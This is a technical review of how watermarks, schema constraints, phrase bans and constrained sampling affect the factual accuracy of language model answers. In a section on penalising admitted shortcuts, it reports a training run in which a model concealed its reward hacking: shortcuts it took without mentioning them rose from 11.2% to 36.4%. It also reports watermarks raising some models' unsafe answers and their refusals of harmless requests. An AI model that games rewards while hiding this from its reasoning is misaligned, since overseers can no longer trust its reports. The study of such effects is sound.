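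This can't easily explain the result for DiPmark, which should preserve the probabilities at any setting of its own strength control. Repeated contexts might explain it. Each passage contained at least three facts of the same type, so an answer could easily use the same words, such as "mg/dL and", before several of them. Without SynthID's rule for repeated contexts, the watermark would favour the same next token each time, and the model might repeat an earlier value where a new one belongs. The researchers don't say in the appendix whether they applied such a rule.

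The losses for KGW and SWEET don't raise this problem, because green lists do change the average probabilities. The smaller losses for the other designs are best read as results for particular versions of the software. A better test would run each question under many keys and compare the results with an equal number of ordinary samples, keeping every other setting the same.

### Medical text

*Factuality Beyond Coherence* (Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues, 2025) tested four watermarks on medical writing. The main model was Meditron 7B, which is Llama 2 further trained on medical text. It continued articles, answered health questions and summarised patients' questions. GPT-4o compared each watermarked text with an unwatermarked one and scored both from 1 to 5 for coherence, relevance and factual accuracy.

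On average, relevance fell by 12.4%, coherence by 11.6% and accuracy by 11.1%. Hastuti and colleagues conclude that watermarks often damage facts more than coherence. Their averages support this for relevance, but accuracy fell slightly less than coherence.

They also used software to find the names of diseases in the texts. Marked texts contained about four disease names per 200 tokens that were not in the reference text. The share of names whose embedding was far from anything in the reference rose by 0.6% (DiPmark) to 3.2% (SWEET) compared with unmarked text. In one case, the model was continuing a passage about pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, and the marked version introduced amphetamine. Not every new name is an error, since a correct answer can mention a disease that the reference leaves out.

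The researchers used each watermark's default settings, so detection rates varied widely in some tasks. The detector recognised 82% of summaries marked with SWEET but only 9% of those marked with DiPmark. The question-answering results allow a fairer comparison, because the detector recognised at least 96% of Meditron's answers with every watermark. Accuracy fell by 4.8% with KGW, 7.5% with SWEET, 8.1% with DiPmark and 16.3% with EXP-edit.

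DiPmark and EXP-edit are both supposed to preserve the model's probabilities, yet they did worse than KGW. EXP-edit's answers had a perplexity of 24.3, compared with 8.7 for unmarked ones. A scheme that preserved the probabilities would leave the text's average predictability unchanged. The marked and unmarked answers therefore probably came from different distributions, perhaps because the software cut off unlikely tokens in one case but not the other. Hastuti and colleagues remark that EXP-edit makes Meditron behave almost like a different model.

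Six people, two of them medical practitioners, checked a sample of the answers watermarked with KGW. The correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.88 for relevance but only 0.61 for factual accuracy. The study is good evidence that watermarks can make medical text from small models worse, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many facts they change.

### Changes in safety and helpfulness

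A refusal also depends on a few words. If a model would begin its answer to a dangerous request with "I can't", but the watermark favours "To" as the first word, the model may go on to give instructions. Verma and colleagues looked for such changes with KGW and Gumbel watermarks on seven models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They used 3,819 harmful prompts and 680 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

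The effects differed between models. Phi-3-Mini refused more of the harmless requests, by 14.2% with KGW and 43.5% with Gumbel. Qwen2 7B refused fewer, by 7.0% and 9.1%, but gave more unsafe answers, by 1.2% and 3.9%. On a test of common misconceptions, graded by GPT-4o mini, both watermarks made the tested models less truthful, KGW more than Gumbel. In one example, a user asked how to get a credit card in a dog's name. Llama replied without the watermark that this was highly unlikely to work, but with the watermark it began listing the requirements, starting with a valid identification number for the dog.

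A fixed key is a plausible explanation for the large changes under Gumbel sampling. Software usually ends every prompt to a chat model with the same few tokens, which mark the start of the reply. A watermark that derives its random numbers from the preceding tokens may then use the same numbers for the first word of every answer. If those numbers happen to make "I" or "Sorry" more likely, the model will refuse more often across the whole test. Another key could have the opposite effect. This would explain why one model became more cautious and another less cautious, but Verma and colleagues did not compare several keys.

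Their remedy is to have the model write several watermarked answers and keep the one that a *reward model*, a separate model trained to score answers by human preferences, scores highest. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gain from choosing among n answers is at least σ√(ln n / (π ln 2)). This lower bound is 0.56σ for two answers and 0.80σ for four, so most of the benefit comes from the second answer. With four answers, every model was about as truthful as its unwatermarked version, or more truthful. The watermark was hardly any easier or harder to detect, because all the candidates contain it.

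Choosing the lowest-perplexity answer instead brought no improvement under KGW, which fits the finding that perplexity predicts factual loss poorly.

The comparison somewhat favours resampling, because it sets the best of several watermarked answers against a single unwatermarked one. An unwatermarked model would also improve if it could choose among four attempts. Resampling therefore compensates for the damage without removing the cause, and it requires more computing. It also works only if the reward model scores factually wrong answers lower. A reward model that favoured pleasant or confident answers would not help with a changed dose.

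Gumbel sampling poses a further problem because a fixed key would produce the same answer four times. Verma and colleagues solved this by adding a second random draw, but the scheme then no longer preserves the model's probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.9 is chosen only about 82% of the time. That is a considerable loss for facts the model usually gets right, and the reward model has to make up for it.

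### Google's test on 20 million answers

Dathathri and colleagues tested the non-distortionary version of SynthID on Gemini's users. They sent a random share of requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for about 20 million answers. The watermarked model received 0.01% more thumbs-up ratings and 0.02% fewer thumbs-down ratings, but neither difference was statistically significant. Google later used the watermark in Gemini.

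Unlike the laboratory studies, the test used a commercial model and real requests, and it assigned the watermark to users at random. If the watermark had made many answers clumsy, repetitive or obviously wrong, the ratings would very probably have shown it. The result also agrees with the mathematics, which predicts no average loss for this version.

Users can't rate an answer lower for an error they don't notice. Suppose the watermark lowered accuracy on questions about exact facts by 2.7 percentage points, such questions made up a fifth of all requests, and users noticed one error in ten. The share of answers with a noticed error would rise by only about 0.05 percentage points.

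There is also less evidence than the 20 million answers suggest, because most people don't rate what they read. Dathathri and colleagues don't give the number of ratings. If users rated 1% of the answers and liked 80% of those, the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.35 points, seven times the effect in this example.

In a smaller experiment, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions and judged correctness separately. They had no significant preference on correctness or any of the four other qualities, and automatic benchmarks showed no difference either. These results are more direct evidence about factual accuracy than the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the questions required explanations of several sentences, and an explanation of why the sky is blue, for example, contains few exact values that a watermark could change.

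## Format and style rules

A format rule can forbid nearly the whole vocabulary at once, while a watermark only makes some words more likely. When another program has to read a model's output, developers often require JSON, a text format that labels each piece of data, as in {"year": 1848}. A *schema* lists the permitted fields and the type of value each can hold. In *constrained decoding*, software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted string, and masks each token that could not lead to one of those strings.

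For a record of the treaty, the software would allow only an opening brace, then the field name in quotation marks, a colon, and digits. The model has no real choice until it reaches the year, and even there it can't write "probably 1848" or "1848 in the old calendar". The schema guarantees that the program can read the answer, but the year could still be wrong.

### Answering before the working is done

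Models solve hard problems more reliably when they write out the steps, because each step becomes part of the prefix for the next one. A schema with only an answer field prevents this. Reddy and colleagues give the example "If 3(2x−1) = 81, what is x?" Dividing both sides by 3 gives 2x − 1 = 27, so x is 14. With a schema whose only field was "answer", the model wrote 27, with a probability of 0.46. That is the value of 2x − 1, so the model had apparently got halfway. When it could write out a solution before filling in the field, it gave 14 a probability of almost 1.

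Adding a field for the reasoning helps only if the model fills it in before the answer. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked models to join the last letters of four names, using JSON mode, a setting that makes a commercial model return valid JSON. GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response, so the reasoning it wrote could not affect its answer.

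Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, compared several ways of getting structured output from GPT-4o mini on 100 hard competition mathematics problems.

| Output | Correct | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, step by step | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, no schema | 51% | 436 |
| Detailed JSON schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

In a forced function call, the model must reply by filling in the inputs of a software function, and in practice it wrote no reasoning first. When Fan made the function optional, the model used it on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%.

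A lack of room to reason doesn't explain the third row, because those answers were longer than the free-text ones. The schema required the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, and a check of each step. When Fan asked for the same things in ordinary prose, GPT-4o mini averaged 53.7% over three runs, compared with 34.3% for JSON. Most of the loss therefore came from the format rather than the longer instructions.

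### A field with no room for "unknown"

A schema can also force a model to state something it has no evidence for. Suppose an archive uses a model to build a database from old letters, and the schema requires a four-digit year for every treaty. One letter mentions a treaty but gives no date. The model would write "unknown" with probability 0.90, "1848" with 0.04, and other years with 0.06 in total. The mask removes "unknown", so "1848" rises to 0.40 and the other years share 0.60. The database then contains a guess that looks the same as the years copied from other letters.

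The archive could avoid this by allowing "null", JSON's marker for a missing value, or by adding a field that records whether the letter gives a date. The model might still guess, but the schema would no longer require it to.

A field that accepts any text has the opposite problem, because the model can fill it without answering. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano when software enforced XML, another labelled format. On mathematics problems, the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." A program that checks only the format would accept such a phrase. The model scored 29.5% on a prompt where its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON.

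### Drafting first and formatting afterwards

Reddy and colleagues propose *draft-conditioned constrained decoding*, which separates solving the problem from formatting the answer. The model first writes an unrestricted draft. In a second run, it receives the question and the draft and fills in the schema with the mask on. The draft raises the probability of the tokens that the schema requires, so the mask shifts the probabilities less.

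They tested six models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics and logic problems. An answer counted only if it was both correct and in the right format. Drafting first raised the average from 32.9% to 43.5%. These are some of the results on a set of 500 mathematics problems, where the first column counts correct drafts in any format:

| Model | Free draft | Schema only | Draft, then schema |
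|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

The method improved every model but left a large gap for the bigger ones. The 14B model recovered only 11.0 of the 28.4 points it had lost. The models lost many correct answers in the second run, where they only had to copy the result from their own draft into the schema. In the four models the researchers checked for this, 73% to 84% of correct drafts led to a correct final answer. The second run almost never corrected a wrong draft.

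Part of the gain comes from letting the model write more. When both methods had the same total number of tokens, the gain for the 1.5B model shrank from 23.2 points to 3.4. In ordinary use, the second run adds little time. Qwen 2.5 7B took about 13% longer to finish the benchmark than with the schema alone.

One of the paper's examples also has a scoring problem. The reference answer is "total + n2 − n1", and the paper marks a competing method's answer, "total − n1 + n2", incorrect even though the two are equivalent. One example doesn't show how often this happened, but it makes the comparison on algebraic answers less certain.

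Other researchers found similar or larger gains from having models reason or answer before formatting. In Fan's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 54.3% when it filled in the detailed schema while reasoning, 82.0% when it reasoned first and formatted afterwards, and 89.0% when it answered in free text. Lee and colleagues had six open models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second request. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Letting the models reason in a hidden scratchpad before giving a single formatted answer produced a larger average gain of 9.2 points, but accuracy worsened in 11 comparisons. The scratchpad also did not prevent the loss of quality in essays and other open-ended writing.

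*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a version that needs only one run. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, and then the software starts enforcing the format.

### Whether bad prompts caused the losses

Tam and colleagues started the argument over whether structured output makes models less accurate in 2024. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.0% accuracy in free text and 49.3% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4%. On tasks where the model only had to choose a category, the format restriction often did no harm and sometimes helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better at picking a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases, probably because the format kept it to a single listed answer.

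Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* that the experiments had compared good prompts with bad ones. He works for .txt, a company that makes software for structured output, but his criticisms are specific and easy to check. One prompt for JSON mode told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or describing the fields. The worked examples contained two names, but every test question contained four.

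The method of extracting answers also affected the scores. Tam and colleagues used a second language model to find the answer in each response. When Kurt applied different methods to one set of their recorded responses, the score was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the language model and 61% with a more flexible pattern. He then repeated the tests on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and structured output did slightly better on all three tasks. On the last-letter task it scored 77% against 73%, a difference of six questions out of 150.

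Tam and colleagues' records partly support him. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to school mathematics problems could not be parsed, which may account for much of its large drop in score. But only 0.13% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers could not be parsed, so its drop must have another cause.

In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) confirmed Kurt's results for Llama 3 8B and then tested GPT-4o mini. On two of the three tasks, the format made little difference. On the third, which asks who holds which object after a series of swaps, the model scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% with an enforced schema. When Castillo added three worked examples to each prompt, the scores fell to 92.7% and 65.9%. So Kurt was right about the flaws in the original study, but better prompts did not remove the loss for every model.

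### The request or the mask

Lee and colleagues gave the six open models the same prompts with and without the mask to find out whether the loss comes from asking for a format or from enforcing it. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The request changed far more answers than these averages suggest. Of the questions the models had answered correctly in free text, they got 24.1% wrong when the prompt asked for a format. Free-text accuracy was 61.5%, so about 15% of all answers went from right to wrong, and roughly 11% must have gone from wrong to right.

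Reddy and colleagues found the reverse. Describing the schema in the prompt lowered their models' scores by at most 5.2 points, and switching on the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28 points.

A difference in scoring may explain part of this disagreement. In that experiment, Reddy and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any format, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.2% with the schema in its prompt and no mask. In their main results, where the answer also had to be valid JSON, the same model scored 40.4% with only a prompt to control the format. Many of its correct answers in the first experiment probably didn't follow the schema, and a format doesn't lower a model's accuracy when the model doesn't follow it. The mask made the model follow the schema, so the whole loss of accuracy appeared when the mask was switched on.

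This can't be the full explanation. In Lee and colleagues' work, the mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, yet accuracy hardly changed. Their models were also newer and may have been trained on more structured output.

Newer commercial models seem to lose less. Lee and colleagues found little or no loss for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, or for GPT-5.4 nano except when software enforced a format other than JSON. Fan, however, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with JSON. Differences between the tests may explain this. Lee and colleagues used a simple schema with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's schema was much longer, the problems were harder, and many of Haiku's answers hit the length limit before they were finished.

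The length limit doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's drop, which was still 28 points when Fan allowed four times as many tokens. Fan theorizes that formatting and reasoning compete for the same limited capacity, so a model's score drops only when problems are near the limit of its ability. Claude Opus 4.7 fits this theory. Its score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on difficult competition problems, although that is a net loss of only seven problems out of 133. Haiku fits less well, because in free text it did as well as the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 89.3% and lost nothing with JSON. If two models with equal scores can have very different amounts of spare capacity, the theory can't predict which one's score will drop.

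### When a constraint improves answers

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest defence of masking. They hold the prompt, the model's written reasoning and the expected format fixed, and assume that the rule permits the correct answer. As in the three-digit example, masking divides that answer's probability by the product of the a's, where each a is the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step. No a is greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall, and it rises if the mask removes any token that would have led the model away from that answer. Masking also can't make a model that always takes the most probable token lose a correct answer, because if its preferred tokens already spell out that answer, it still picks them under the mask.

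The proof is sound, but its definition of a correct answer includes only those in the required format. Suppose a model gives the right answer in JSON with probability 0.30 and in an ordinary sentence with probability 0.50, and a wrong answer with probability 0.10 in each format. A program that reads only JSON would find a right answer 30% of the time. A mask that allows only JSON raises this to 0.30/0.40 = 75%. For a person who can read both formats, the mask lowers accuracy from 80% to 75%.

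Some of the measured gains come from making the output readable to the scoring program. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school mathematics in JSON without a mask, because it hardly ever produced output that the program could read. With a mask, it scored 86.7%. A common fault across the study was wrapping correct JSON in the marks that chat assistants use to display code.

The content of the answers improved because of what Nguyen and colleagues call *validity constraints*, which use something known about the answer in advance. In the last-letter task, the answer must have exactly four letters. The table shows accuracy when the models reasoned freely first and the mask applied only to the final answer.

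| Model | No mask | Format only | Format and four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

In one case a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, one from each of four names, but wrote "oya" as its answer. A rule requiring four letters made it write "oyaa". The rule worked because the model's reasoning was right and it slipped only when writing the answer. If the model had missed a name and listed only three letters, the rule would have forced it to add a fourth. The answer would still be wrong, but its length, the only visible sign of the mistake, would now be right.

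Nguyen and colleagues also forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped, but it lowered Qwen 3.5 4B's score on a 2026 mathematics competition by 6.6 points. They conclude that rules on reasoning help only when they enforce a good path, and developers rarely know beforehand whether the path is good.

Their results also show that reasoning inside JSON can severely reduce accuracy even without a mask. On a version of the task with eight names, SmolLM3 3B produced readable JSON 97.6% of the time but never got the answer right. When it reasoned in ordinary text and gave only the answer in JSON, it was right 14.4% of the time. A developer who needs structured output is therefore safest applying the format only to the final answer, with a schema that allows every answer that could be true.

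### Banning words and phrases

Developers also ban individual words to keep a product's tone consistent or to remove the stock phrases that make text sound machine-written. In a small controlled test of such a ban, Nguyen and colleagues asked a model whether film reviews were "Positive" or "Negative". In one version, software blocked both words and allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing".

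Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points on the four models. Qwen 3.5 4B went from 94.6% to 85.8%, which more than doubled its error rate. Nguyen and colleagues call the result promising for content filters, because most answers kept their meaning. The drop is also a warning, since these words have obvious synonyms and the model had to produce only one of them. Prompting the model for the same two words that the software blocked may have made the drop worse.

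A ban is harder to enforce one token at a time when the word or phrase spans several tokens. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also bans "cat" and every other word that begins with that token. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Antislop* by waiting until the whole phrase has appeared. They developed the method for fiction, where models overuse certain expressions. Gemma 3 12B, for example, used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as human writers do.

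The Antislop sampler compares the text with a list of banned phrases as the model writes. When it finds one, it goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. A MemFree filter would change only the last token of a match, but here the model can reword the whole phrase. The new probability is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s sets the strength of the ban, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (practically absolute). The sampler also discards any token with less than a set fraction of the top token's probability, such as a tenth. If the banned token still wins the new draw, the sampler lets it stand.

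This allows a banned word through when nothing else fits. Suppose "tapestry" is banned and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the next candidate, "mural", has 0.0005. At s = 0.2 the probability of "tapestry" falls to 0.0099, which is still about twenty times the probability of "mural", so the sampler discards "mural" and keeps "tapestry".

The outcome depends heavily on s. At s = 0.4, which Paech and colleagues found best overall, "tapestry" would fall to about 0.0001 and "mural" would become the most likely word. The banned word would remain at most about one time in six. In their test at that setting, models could still use banned phrases when a user explicitly asked for them, presumably because the alternatives were even less likely than "mural" is here.

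The sampler removed every banned phrase from Gemma's stories, and a model judge rated the writing slightly higher than before. Banning the first tokens of 8,000 phrases instead cut the rating from 67.8 to 28 out of 100 and left the text repetitive and misspelled. But the sampler has to go back and redraw text, which slowed writing by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000.

To avoid this delay, Paech and colleagues also trained the model to avoid the banned phrases. Each time the sampler went back, they recorded the first token of the banned phrase and several acceptable alternatives. Their training method, *final token preference optimization* (FTPO), raises the scores of the alternatives until they exceed the banned token's score by a set margin. It also penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens. The team compared FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), the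 method ParaPO is based on.

| Gemma 3 12B | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92.4% | 68.9 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83.4% | 67.5 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82.0% | 63.0 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81.4% | 54.6 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

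FTPO did less damage than DPO on every measure. It still lowered the general knowledge score by three points with the shorter list of banned phrases, but not with the longer one, so the number of phrases can't be the reason. The drop may be variation between training runs.

None of these tests shows whether a ban makes factual writing less accurate. MMLU's multiple-choice answers are too short to contain most banned phrases. The writing tests used fiction, where replacing "Elara" with "Nadia" does no harm. In a news report about a real person called Elara, the same replacement would be a factual error, even though the sentence would still read well.

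### Short answers and simple words

An instruction to be brief forces a model to leave something out, even though it forbids no particular word. In 2025, Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, found with its Phare benchmark that instructions to answer briefly made most of the tested models less reliable about facts. In the worst cases, the instructions lowered the models' resistance to inventing things by 20%.

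A likely reason is that correcting a mistake takes more words than going along with it. If a user asks for a one-line answer about why the treaty was signed in 1849, the model can give a reason in one line, but it needs more space to also point out that the year was 1848. Under a strict limit, the correction is the easiest part to drop, and the user comes away more confident of the wrong date.

In experiments on format, Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of free and formatted answers and found that 71% of the formatted ones were shorter. Right answers turned wrong least often when the two versions were about the same length. Among the answers that the format shortened most, more than 40% of those that had been right became wrong, and the rate was similarly high among the answers that grew most. This is a correlation, and hard questions might cause both the changes in length and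 the errors.

Writing a long version first may help with brevity too. Reddy and colleagues asked for summaries of at most 256 tokens on general topics, either directly or by compressing a longer draft. A model judge chose the compressed drafts about 80% of the time, including for faithfulness. But the judge had no reference text for checking facts, so this result is weak evidence that the compressed drafts were more accurate.

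A rule on reading level works more like a ban because it excludes difficult words, which in technical subjects are often the most precise ones. If a leaflet for patients has to avoid "antibiotic", a model might write "medicine for infections". That phrase also covers drugs against viruses and fungi, which makes it hard to state correctly that antibiotics don't work on viruses. The model could keep the term and explain it, but that would make the text longer. Requiring both simple words and a short answer therefore leaves less room for accuracy than requiring either alone. None of the studies above tested reading-level rules, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

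### A penalty on admitting shortcuts

Developers can also affect what a model says by penalising certain statements during training. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which it did this by accident. Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended, but the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

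A model penalised for shortcuts that appear in its written reasoning can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. In one case, shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so its written reasoning became a worse account of what it did. Anyone judging the training by that reasoning would have thought it more successful than it was. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

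## Ways to meet a constraint with less change of meaning

A rule that forbids some answers need not change the relative probabilities of the others. If a model is four times as likely to give one permitted answer as another, it can still give that answer four times as often under the rule. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim as keeping these proportions, which gives each permitted text the fair share described earlier.

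Suppose a user asks about the treaty, a filter forbids ten consecutive words of the article, and the model has only three possible answers (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Model alone | With masking | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "After months of talks the treaty was signed in 1848" | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| "The two sides signed it in 1848" | 8% | 8% | 80% |
| "After months of talks the treaty was signed in 1849" | 2% | 92% | 20% |

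With masking, the filter acts only at the tenth word. By then the model has begun with "After" 92% of the time, and the only ending left is "1849", the wrong year. A method that met the target would give the wrong year only 20% of the time, but that is still ten times the model's own error rate, because the rule removed mostly correct answers. Rules against copying often have this effect, since a copied sentence usually repeats its source's facts correctly.

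### Discarding whole answers

In *rejection sampling*, the software discards each complete answer that breaks the rule and has the model start again. It accepts every answer that follows the rule, so the permitted answers keep exactly the same relative proportions as they had without the rule.

If the permitted answers have a total probability of *a*, the model needs 1/*a* attempts on average, which is 10 in the treaty example. If the rule permits one answer in 50, the average is 50 attempts, but 36% of requests would still have no permitted answer after 50 attempts, and about 5% would have none after 150. The attempts can run in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

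Regenerating an answer until it meets the constraint takes many more attempts when answers are long. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that if each token has a probability p of breaking the rule, an answer of d tokens passes with probability (1 − p)ᵈ. At p = 1%, an answer of 200 tokens takes between seven and eight attempts on average, and one of 1,000 tokens takes about 23,000.

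An anti-copying filter such as Copilot's rarely acts in ordinary use, so most requests would need only one attempt. Requests for memorised text would need more, because nearly every attempt may produce the same copy. Telling the model about the rule beforehand can reduce the number of attempts. If an instruction raises the share of permitted answers from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5, the average number of attempts falls from 50 to 5. For format rules, the unconstrained draft that Reddy and colleagues place before the schema helps in a similar way.

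Rejection sampling needs only finished answers, so a developer can use it with a commercial model that doesn't reveal its probabilities. But it works only if the model can give different answers to the same prompt. A model that always picks the most probable token will repeat the rejected answer, and so will one with a Gumbel watermark and a fixed key.

Retrying doesn't help if every permitted answer is false. Suppose a user asks for the full name of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and the rule forbids answers longer than 50 characters. The software discards the right name every time the model writes it and accepts the first wrong name that is short enough. A limit on the number of attempts, followed by an open refusal, makes a wrong answer less likely, but one can still pass on an early attempt.

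### Estimating how a partial text will end

Masking doesn't account for how likely a partial text is to end within the rules if the model continues freely. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this probability *expected future grammaticality* in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. If software multiplied each token's probability by the expected future grammaticality of the text with that token added, then rescaled the results, the model could write one token at a time and still match the target distribution.

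In the treaty example, "After" has a probability of 0.92, but only 1 in 46 of the answers that start with it is permitted, so the product is 0.02. "The" has a probability of 0.08 and always leads to a permitted answer, so its product is 0.08. Rescaling the two products to add up to 1 gives the target, 20% and 80%.

A real model has too many possible continuations to add up. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with the same assumption as masking, which is that any partial text that can still end within the rules will do so. After each answer, ASAp works back from the last token to the first and subtracts the probability that the mask removed. If the first answer ended in "1849", it would lower the estimate for "After" from 1 to 1/46, and the next answer would begin with "The" 80% of the time.

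The first answer is therefore no better than with masking, and later ones improve only if the model keeps answering the same prompt. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral 7B for each of 36 problems, which involved writing short programs or marking the grammatical structure of sentences. On a problem about combining names, 1,588 samples were correct with ASAp and 12 with masking. On one about turning names into initials, only 69 were correct with ASAp and 363 with masking, because ASAp was still far from the target and masking happened to favour the most likely output. The researchers conclude that ASAp does not strongly affect how many tasks the model solves.

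ASAp is also slow. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that it can need thousands of samples before it starts to approach the target. When Özgü and colleagues ran it with a full grammar for SQL, the database language, one sample took about 84 minutes because ASAp keeps a separate record of every partial text. Their method, which trains a small correction once in advance, took three to four seconds.

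### Going back to an earlier word

Li and colleagues' method, AdapTrack, corrects the current answer instead of the next one. At each step the software checks which next tokens the rule allows and recalculates the probabilities of all the tokens already written. It keeps each token with a probability equal to the token's new probability divided by its old one. If it drops a token, it draws a different one and the model continues from there.

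In the earlier "matrix_rank" example, the probability of starting with "matrix" should be 0.55% instead of about 60%. The software therefore keeps "matrix" only 0.91% of the time. Otherwise it goes back and most likely chooses the correct name, "linalg.matrix_rank".

Li and colleagues tested this on 419 functions whose names had gained a prefix in a newer version of a software library. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B had the largest relative improvement, naming the right function 10.98% of the time with masking and 50.60% with AdapTrack. The gains were between 10.8 and 13.7 points on code that programmers had published on GitHub, and mostly below five points on general programming problems. AdapTrack ran the model about 20% more often than masking did when the old names were valid, and 60% more often when only the new names were.

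On Park and colleagues' problems, AdapTrack's output was closest to the target on average, while ASAp's was slightly further from it than masking's. The proof that AdapTrack preserves the model's proportions covers only the texts the method has explored while writing, so a branch it has never tried may still get too much probability.

Melcer and colleagues use a similar method, AprAD, that backtracks only after the model has written something forbidden. Their test is the closest of these to an anti-copying filter, because it restricts ordinary prose. They asked Mistral 7B to write without a given vowel, on topics such as elephants and the Mona Lisa. Four AI researchers rated the texts without knowing which method produced each one.

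| Method | Quality (1 to 5) | Model calls per token |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 4.68 | 1 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 1 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 321 |

ASAp often reached the limit of 2,000 calls after a word or two. With masking, the model misspelled words to avoid the banned letter. In a history of artificial intelligence without the letter A, the masked model listed "Clrk Quincy Shrffngton" among the pioneers and used Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. AprAD's version left out the names and referred to "pioneering minds", which is vaguer but not false.

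The raters judged quality rather than accuracy, though. AprAD's instructions for tying a tie, written without the letter O, included an invented "bracelet end" and "thin fabric 'shelf'". The scores are also rough, because there were only 25 texts for each method. A ban on a vowel affects nearly every sentence, so a filter that acts once a page would probably need far fewer extra calls.

### Writing several drafts at once

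Another approach, *sequential Monte Carlo*, has the model write several masked drafts in parallel. At each step, the software multiplies each draft's weight by the total probability of the tokens the rule allowed. From time to time, it copies drafts with high weights and drops those with low ones.

Of 25 drafts of the treaty answer, about 23 would begin with "After" and two with "The". At the tenth word, the weight of each "After" draft falls to 1/46, for a total of 0.5, while the two "The" drafts keep a total weight of 2. Choosing a draft in proportion to these weights gives the correct year 80% of the time, as the target requires. But with only four drafts, there is a 72% chance that all of them begin with "After", in which case reweighting can't recover the correct year.

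Lipkin and colleagues reduced the computation this requires by estimating the allowed probability from a few sampled tokens instead of checking the whole vocabulary. The table gives accuracy and time per request for versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Masking | Ten free drafts, invalid ones discarded | Five masked drafts, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 56.9% (1.1 s) | 60.0% (2.8 s) | 60.8% (5.3 s) |
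| JSON documents | 78.1% (3.8 s) | 84.5% (6.2 s) | 90.3% (10.5 s) |
| Planning goals | 18.0% (0.8 s) | 20.5% (4.6 s) | 52.8% (2.6 s) |

For SQL, discarding invalid drafts did about as well as reweighting and took half the time. The JSON scores measure only whether a document fits its schema, so they are evidence of better compliance but not of better content. The large gain on planning goals comes partly from the rule itself, which tests each goal against a correct plan. A copying filter contains no such information about the right answer.

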